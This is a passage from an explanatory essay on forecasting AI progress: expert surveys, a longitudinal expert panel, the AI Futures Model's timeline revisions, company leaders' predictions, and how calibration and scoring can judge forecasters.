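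AlphaZero is a partial counterexample to the barrier, since even leading grandmasters learned from ideas found in its network. A computer can therefore form concepts that people have not taught it, at least where exact rules let it generate its own data. Outside games, it would have to check new concepts against the physical world. Genewein and colleagues think this could make the growth of machine intelligence depend on the speed of experiments rather than computing.

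### Why AI may not stop at human level

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless consider it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. Even if no single system ever became better than a human expert, computing power would still grow, and they cite a rough estimate that the number of AI workers could multiply by about 25 each year. At that rate, 1,000 systems would become more than 15 million in three years. The systems could divide up a problem as a company or a research field does, and a single manager could communicate directly with all of them.

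This argument is stronger for problems with many separate parts, such as testing thousands of possible materials, than for problems that depend on one difficult idea. Genewein and colleagues leave open which tasks groups would be good at. More workers would not help predict the toss of a fair coin, and would help little in predicting the weather a month ahead.

In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list problems that once seemed to block AI but were later overcome. Computers struggled for decades to tell pictures of cats from pictures of cars, until a neural network called AlexNet did far better than earlier programs in 2012. AlphaGo was later the first program to master Go, and GPT-3 was the first to write fluently, in 2020. In July 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares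 named long-term memory and consistent planning as current weaknesses, obvious when models played the video game Pokémon. They expected researchers to overcome these too, partly because the field had about six times as many research teams as in 2012. The length of tasks that AI can complete has since grown from hours to about a working week, which supports their forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares's list of obstacles that AI has overcome is a good reason not to bet on any particular weakness of today's models lasting. It is weaker evidence about how far AI can surpass people. Everyone knew that recognising cats and writing fluently were possible because people could already do both. There is no such guarantee for performance that no person has reached, although there was plenty of room to outperform people at Go and at predicting protein structure. A list of successes also leaves out remaining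 problems, such as the confident false statements that developers have reduced but not eliminated. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is unclear whether any important obstacles are left, or how long they would take to overcome.

Most of the obstacles on their list were faults in the machines, which better engineering could fix, but chance and chaos are properties of the task. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections, researchers could remove every weakness of current AI and it would still predict them little better than the best human forecasters do.

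### How a small lead in skill can become a large lead in results

A small lead can matter a great deal even where there is little room for improvement. In the election example, the perfect forecaster's score was only 0.01 better than the ordinary one's, a difference that is hard to detect in a forecasting tournament. But if a betting market shares the ordinary forecaster's view, it might sell a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the candidate wins. The ticket is worth 70 cents on average, so the perfect forecaster makes an average profit of about 17% on each bet and could earn a lot of money.

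Repetition has a similar effect. The table shows how often a competitor with a 55% chance of winning each contest wins most of a series of independent contests.

| Contests in the series | Chance of winning the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

A small lead also grows when the winner can reinvest. If two companies start at the same size, and one makes decisions that earn it 1% more each month than the other and reinvests the difference, it will be 3.3 times as large as its rival after ten years and about 11 times as large after twenty. The difference in any single month might be too small to notice.

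Long plans magnify small differences in reliability even without an opponent. If all 100 steps of a plan must succeed, a planner who gets each step right 99% of the time completes the plan 37% of the time. One who gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. Their scores on a test of single steps would differ by less than one percentage point.

These calculations leave out competitors' reactions. Profitable bets move the market's price towards the true probability, and other traders copy whoever keeps winning. Rivals can also rent the same AI, so a company's advantage lasts only until they catch up, unless it can keep using a better model than they can. Genewein and colleagues expect older and cheaper models to be enough for much routine work, but not for adversarial work such as defending computer networks, where even a slightly stronger attacker may get through.

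## Expert surveys and dated forecasts

None of the evidence so far gives a date, so forecasters have to use judgement to weigh trends, laboratory data and possible limits. They have done this through surveys, expert panels, models and prediction sites. Most have asked when AI will match or surpass people, but very few have asked how long it will then take to get far ahead.

### Surveys of AI researchers

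In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people, mostly AI researchers, to take a survey, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2040, and a 90% chance by 2075.

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that all human occupations would be fully automatable by 2116.

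The second of these dates should be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Different respondents answered the two questions, and those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, which may have made them think of more obstacles.

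The survey also asked for dates in two ways. Some respondents gave the chance that machines would reach a milestone by a certain year, while others gave the year in which the chance would reach a certain level. The first method tends to produce later dates. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) take such large effects as a sign that most experts have not thought much about these forecasts.

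Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative than the dates. A year earlier, AI Impacts had obtained forecasts of 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations, so both dates became much earlier within twelve months. Forecasts also depend on who is asked. When the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its followers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply, half of them answered 2030 or earlier.

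### A panel that keeps forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that regularly answers new questions, so it can track changes and eventually score its members. The panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

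The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much as the human labour, and the comparison is with people's performance in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these median forecasts:

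| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |

The experts gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. With an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

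RAND (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations reviewed trends and surveys and considered AGI plausible much earlier, between 2030 and 2040 or possibly sooner. But they defined AGI as matching people at most economically useful cognitive work, while the panel's definition requires beating very good professionals in every non-physical occupation. Some of the difference therefore comes from the definitions rather than from expectations about the speed of progress.

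The panel's forecasts of AI's impact also rose over nine months. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Superforecasters raised their forecast by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. Both groups' averages are now close to 8, the level of electricity.

Its near-term forecasts have been too cautious. In the eighth survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Experts expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030 and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Naam's conversion from index scores puts the best models well beyond eight hours by September 2026.

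The fourth survey, in late 2025, concerned AI research. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems at the time, so the model had solved five. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, which makes the five-year error look more dramatic than it was.

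In one of the panel's most quoted results, experts estimated that 23% of panelists would later choose rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, as the best match. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario happening, but corrected its wording after a critic explained the error in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025). Someone certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose the scenario would give the same answer as someone with no idea which scenario would win the vote. The newer AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

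### Three stages in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project forecasts individual steps from today's models to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues divide its model into three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire programming staff. The original version extends METR's time-horizon trend to the length at which this seems possible. It then allows for slower growth in computing power, help from AI in research, and doublings that get faster.
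2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI now does the research that improves AI. How fast it progresses depends on whether its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

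The model's last stage has two general milestones. One is expert-level AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other is superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

Chess ratings illustrate the size of this gap. If the median professional player is rated 2500, Carlsen's record of 2882 is 382 points higher. A superintelligent player would need to beat that record by twice that margin, or 764 points, for a rating of 3646. The best programs are rated at about that level or higher, although human and program ratings are not strictly comparable. By this definition, a superintelligent system would lead people in almost every field by roughly as much as machines already do in chess.

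The model's results depend heavily on guesses, and its developers say that data support only some of its inputs. Under Eli Lifland's central estimates, improving research taste alone would not produce an accelerating loop, because each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

### How the dates have moved

An earlier version of the model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. That version gave 2027 or 2028 for an AI slightly more capable than the automated coder. The December 2025 version put the same milestone three to five years later. Most of the change came from better modelling, not from disappointing progress. The old version had left out the rising difficulty of software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much partly automated research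 would speed up progress.

New evidence then led to earlier forecasts. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one.

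In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list their earlier median forecasts for expert-level AI, which they call AGI. The table adds the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
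| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The table also shows that 2027 was the year the *AI 2027* forecasters considered most likely, and that Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028. A year can be the most likely one even if AI will probably arrive after it, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years. Several newspapers made the common mistake of treating 2027 as a confident prediction, and reported the later dates as a retreat from it.

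The two forecasters share a model and most of their data, but their medians have stayed about four years apart. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland broke down the difference in their forecasts for the automated coder. With Kokotajlo's central estimates, the model gives June 2028. Using Lifland's doubling time moves this to October 2028. Kokotajlo thinks the automated coder needs an 80% time horizon of one year, while Lifland thinks it needs 125 years, and using Lifland's figure moves the date to December 2029.

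Making the requirement 125 times as high therefore adds only 14 months. That is about seven more doublings, which would take 31 months at Lifland's 4.5 months each, but the model assumes that doublings get faster. In December, Kokotajlo calculated that a constant doubling time would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if the faster recent trend continued. Whether doublings speed up can thus matter more than large disagreements about what AI needs to be able to do.

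In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. Under the first, the speed-up has to reach 20-fold. Kokotajlo estimates that it is twofold today, so the part that AI adds must grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. At his rate of one doubling every five months, that takes 21 months, which gives May 2028.

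All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress had been about 75% as fast as in the scenario. That pace would put the automated coder in mid-2027, or early 2028 if the true figure was 60%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for every method and already had dates in mind. They acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased.

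The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Brendan Halstead lowered this to 60% because the model leaves out possible bottlenecks. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Since August, these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically possible. Earlier ones treated deliberate slowdowns inconsistently. If governments or companies wait between generations of models, the actual dates will be later than forecast, even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

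### Prediction sites and company leaders

Forecasters on public sites expect AGI earlier than the expert panel does. In February 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 2033, with a one in four chance by 2029. In May, a combined forecast from Metaculus and two prediction markets was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. People who forecast AI on these sites are probably more interested in AI than the average expert, and the sites' definitions of AGI differ from the panel's.

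The earliest dates come from people who run AI companies.

| Person | Date of statement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to surpass any single person by the end of 2025, and almost certain to surpass all people combined by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
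| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |

All four are interested parties. A forecast that AI will soon transform the economy helps a company attract investors and staff, and people who choose to lead AI companies probably already expected fast progress. But they also see unreleased models and know how much computing power their companies have ordered, so their forecasts may contain useful information even if the dates are biased.

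### From human level to far beyond it

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after reaching human level machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. The most-cited researchers in their sample gave lower median estimates of 5% and 50%.

The overall answers fit an almost constant chance of about 5% per year, which gives a median wait of 13 to 15 years. The respondents apparently thought that a sudden jump was possible but unlikely, and that AI would probably get far ahead eventually.

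AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2022. The median AI researcher surveyed gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of outperforming them at every task. In both surveys, the typical respondent did not expect machines' lead to become enormous within months.

The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter interval. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three. These chances imply a median of a little over two years. Lifland's interval also starts earlier than the one in the surveys, because an automated coder may still be worse than people at many other tasks.

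The model alone gave a slower forecast, with chances of 26% and 43%. Lifland raised these chances mainly because the model leaves out AI's possible contribution to chip design and production and to the wider economy. Kokotajlo's central estimates give an interval of one year. Substituting Lifland's estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves would lengthen it to 1.75 years.

The August version of the model includes the time needed to retrain an AI after each software improvement, which makes very fast jumps less likely. However, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves because of unpublished, preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

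The survey and model estimates differ by about a factor of six, and there is no track record to show which is more reliable. Survey respondents answered without a detailed account of how the interval would unfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland have one, but Kokotajlo trusts their model even less on this question than on the date of the automated coder. He expected little new evidence in 2026 and thought that disputes about how to model this period mattered more than the exact value of any input.

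### Forecasts that came true too soon or too late

Forecasts with near deadlines provide a better record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares that year's results with predictions that 421 people made through the AI Digest around the start of 2025.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% | Much too low |
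| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much too low |
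| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Much too high |

The group was unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, but its errors within a single year went in both directions. It underestimated revenue and two of the five test scores. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because people expected companies to train specifically for a famous test.

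Longer-range forecasts have also been both too early and too late. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 was too early. Models a year later still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, so they had not surpassed every individual person.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was unusually accurate, but it erred in both directions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI first beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, not in 2025 as he had predicted, while the rise in AI propaganda he expected had not happened. Overall progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* forecast.

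Another early forecast that will soon be tested is Anthropic's prediction that systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would exist by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected this to be clearly wrong by mid-2027, though it expected AI to roughly double the speed of research engineering. The Riemann proof shows that AI can help produce mathematics at that level, but not that it can do the same in most disciplines.

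### The Millennium Prize forecast

The expert panel's best-known miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help solve one. The median forecast was about 20% by 2030 in both groups and 60% by 2040 among the experts. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

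The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so AI did this in November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey. If the panel had spread its 20% evenly over the years to 2030, it would have given AI less than a 5% chance of doing this by the end of that month.

The question's rules make it less clear that the forecast was wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it cannot recognise the Riemann proof before late 2028. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier Millennium problem the institute has recognised as solved. A similar delay would make the correct answer for 2030 "no",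 even though a computer has already checked the proof.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030. The biggest influence on this forecast was a statement by Hassabis in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Although Hassabis was an interested party, Mayland gave his statement substantial weight, which brought his forecast closer than the panel's to what happened.

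Metaculus users faced the same difficulty with wording. In late 2025, they put the probability at 38% for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to be peer-reviewed. The Riemann proof would probably not count, because Alpöge guided Claude through much of the work. In June 2026, the median forecast for this question was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters.

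### What one miss shows and what many would show

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 20% chance happen about one time in five, so one such event happening doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. If ten independent events each have a 20% chance of happening, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will.

The Riemann proof still provides some evidence about the forecasters. When an event happens that Mayland considered twice as likely as the panel did, it is evidence in his favour by a factor of two. This justifies trusting him somewhat more on similar questions, but a lucky guess could have the same effect.

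The evidence is much stronger with many forecasts. If a panel gave 20% to each of 50 independent events, about 10 should happen, and the total would usually be between 4 and 16. If 25 happened, the panel would clearly be too cautious. But AI questions are rarely independent. One better training method could make dozens of forecasts about mathematics and coding come true together, so 50 such questions might provide no more evidence than five or ten unrelated ones.

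A good forecaster must also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose one fifth of a large set of events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but gets an average Brier score of 0.16. If another forecaster gives 80% to a fifth of the events and 5% to the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated, the average score is better, at 0.07. Comparing scores on the same questions would therefore show who can identify coming advances, as well as whose probabilities are too high or too low.

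EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four platforms, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened. However, forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased, so a good overall record does not guarantee reliable forecasts about AI.

Short-term accuracy may also be weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores matter for general ability. To learn who understands the interval between human level and superintelligence, researchers would need to score forecasts of how quickly AI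 extends its lead in particular fields after passing the best people in them.
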